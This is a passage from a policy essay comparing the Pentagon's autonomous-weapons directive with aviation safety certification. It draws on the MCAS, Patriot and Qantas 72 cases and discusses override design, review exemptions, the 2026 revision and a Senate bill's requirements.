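The directive's definition of failure includes human error, confusing interfaces, jamming, decoys and false signals. It is more complete than aviation's hazard classes, which do not account for an enemy. But it requires only "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements and gives no figure comparable to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Pentagon officials are supposed to set the thresholds separately.

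The directive requires the operator's interface to "provide transparent feedback on system status". A small mode label could meet this requirement, but Turkish Airlines 1951 had one, the word RETARD, and three pilots did not act on it in time. The requirement for "clear procedures" to "activate and deactivate" functions is more useful. It would have helped the crew of Lufthansa 1829, who had the switches they needed but no procedure for using them.

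| Requirement | US aviation law and guidance | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose every trigger | Partly met: manufacturers must inform the FAA | Partly met: training must cover how the autonomy works and its limits |
| Confirm independently | Partly met: no single failure may be catastrophic | Absent |
| Cap the authority | No general rule, but the redesigned MCAS has a cap | Partly met: limits on time and area, none on the number of shots |
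| Prevent silent repetition | No general rule, but the redesigned MCAS meets it | Absent |
| Announce change and reason | Largely met for failures that need crew action | Partly met: status, but no reason |
| Override under load | Partly met: limits on control forces | Partly met: strongest for supervised weapons |
| Unwarned, ordinary operators | Partly met: realistic response times | Partly met: realistic tests, but no requirement for surprise |

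The directive's override rule is strongest for "operator-supervised" weapons. Their operators must be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", so the standard includes having enough time to intervene. The directive also allows autonomous weapons without such supervision if senior officials approve them.

Something close to a list of triggers already exists for testers. When a weapon's software changes after its first operational tests, testers have to look for new "operating states". If the change affects how the weapon can move from one state to another, they may have to test the whole system again. For Patriot, one such move would be from standby to ready in automatic mode. Giving operators the same information in plain words would meet much of the disclosure requirement with little extra work.

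#### Weapons that skip the senior review

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms or mission requires a new approval, which might catch a change like Boeing's enlargement of MCAS.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against objects such as missiles, when an attack is "time-critical" or large enough to overwhelm the defence. Patriot, the type of weapon that killed three friendly airmen, almost certainly qualifies for this exemption, although the directive's rules on design and testing still apply to it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons if the military need is urgent.

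Outsiders can hardly check how the review works in practice, because the Pentagon has revealed little about which weapons go through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that the directive also does not bind the CIA, even though the agency has used armed drones abroad.

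#### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, a definition that could support stronger rules on displays and overrides.

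A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks a rushed update could pose to American troops and allies. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' judgement over the use of force.

The deadline was 3 September. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from about that date, still treated the update as pending. As of December 2026, the 2023 version appears to be the latest public one.

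The Pentagon will need people to apply the new text, whatever it contains. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported in October that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

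### Secrecy, time, cost and misuse

The seven requirements also have drawbacks. An enemy who learns a weapon's triggers can set them off deliberately or avoid them. But operators don't need exact thresholds, so the speeds and angles in the software can stay secret. A Patriot crew needs to know that a descending jet with no IFF reply can look like an anti-radiation missile, and how to tell the two apart.

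It is harder to decide what to tell the people whom a mistake would kill. The Tornado's crew would have benefited from knowing which flight paths Patriot would classify as a missile's, but any allied squadron given this information could leak it. Commanders could instead give pilots safe routes and heights without explaining why, though a pilot with a damaged aircraft may be unable to follow them.

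Confirmation takes time and can block justified shots. In 2003 Patriot engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft. Suppose a second check would have saved both aircraft and the three airmen in them, and each missile that got through would have killed 28 people, as the Scud did at Dhahran. The nine missiles would have killed 252 people, so the check would have saved lives overall only if it blocked less than about 1.2% of the justified shots. Most missiles would probably have killed fewer people, so the check could have blocked a larger share and still saved lives overall, but an unreliable check could still do more harm than good.

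The time available for a check depends on how much warning there is. If an interceptor has to launch at least 20 seconds before a missile arrives, a 10-second check is possible with 60 seconds of warning but not with 25. When there is too little time, a designer can still do some of the checking in advance, for example by blocking fire around known friendly aircraft, as C-RAM does.

Realistic tests are expensive, partly because each crew can be surprised by a given fault only once. If 30 unwarned crews all respond correctly, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1%, about 300 crews would all have to respond correctly. Much smaller tests can still expose a bad design. If two crews in three fail to handle a false MCAS activation, as happened in service, there is only a 1 in 27 chance that three unwarned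 crews in a simulator would all cope. Patriot crews work at screens, so testers could feed them false tracks with the launchers disconnected, which should cost far less than live firing.

An override can also fail if an operator panics and stops a justified shot, or if an enemy jams or imitates the command. The White House memorandum partly addresses this by requiring that no company or adversary be able to disable a military AI system. A switch in the control station is harder to interfere with than a radio command, but a loitering weapon has no crew on board to press one. The weapon can stop attacking by default if its link fails, but an enemy could then disarm it by jamming.

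Overriding the system to stop a shot should take one action, but overriding it to fire into a sector it has blocked to protect a friendly aircraft should take more, perhaps the agreement of two people. A frightened crew is most likely to want to override the block when the crew is wrong about the target.

### Proposals for certification

The most detailed proposal now before Congress is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes its main requirements. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to stop an engagement, provide adequate monitoring data, record the data and logic used to select targets, and have a fail-safe that enables manual control. The bill would also turn the directive's existing review process into law.

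The records would help investigators more than operators. A flight recorder can't prevent its own aircraft from crashing, but investigators needed recorders to count the 26 MCAS commands on Lion Air 610. Working recorders would also have made it easier to check the soldiers' accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown.

The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be its most valuable provision, because no single unit runs its weapons for enough hours to learn much about rare faults. In 2003, a shared record might have alerted the Patriot units in Kuwait to the false tracks in Jordan. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

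The manual fail-safe would be more useful if the bill also specified how much time the crew must have to act, since a crew that gets control back seconds before a missile arrives can do little.

Liang was unsure whether Congress would pass the bill. The House committee's version leaves more of the details to the Pentagon. The Senate version would also rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

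None of this amounts to certification in the aviation sense. The FAA is independent of the manufacturer and can refuse to certify an aircraft, although it relied too heavily on Boeing's work for the MAX. Under both the directive and the Senate bill, the Pentagon would approve weapons that it also buys and uses. The outside certification Cummings wants would need testers with access to secret designs and the power to refuse approval.

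It would also need agreed test methods. The White House memorandum directs defence and intelligence officials to submit standard methods for testing AI by 3 October 2026, but it requires publication only "where appropriate".

Certifiers would also have to decide what counts as a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, even when it runs far from the launcher. The Qantas 72 accident supports this, because the false data came from an air data unit that did not move any control surface. A broad definition could bring much ordinary mapping and intelligence software under review, so a workable boundary might include only software whose output can start, stop or redirect an attack.
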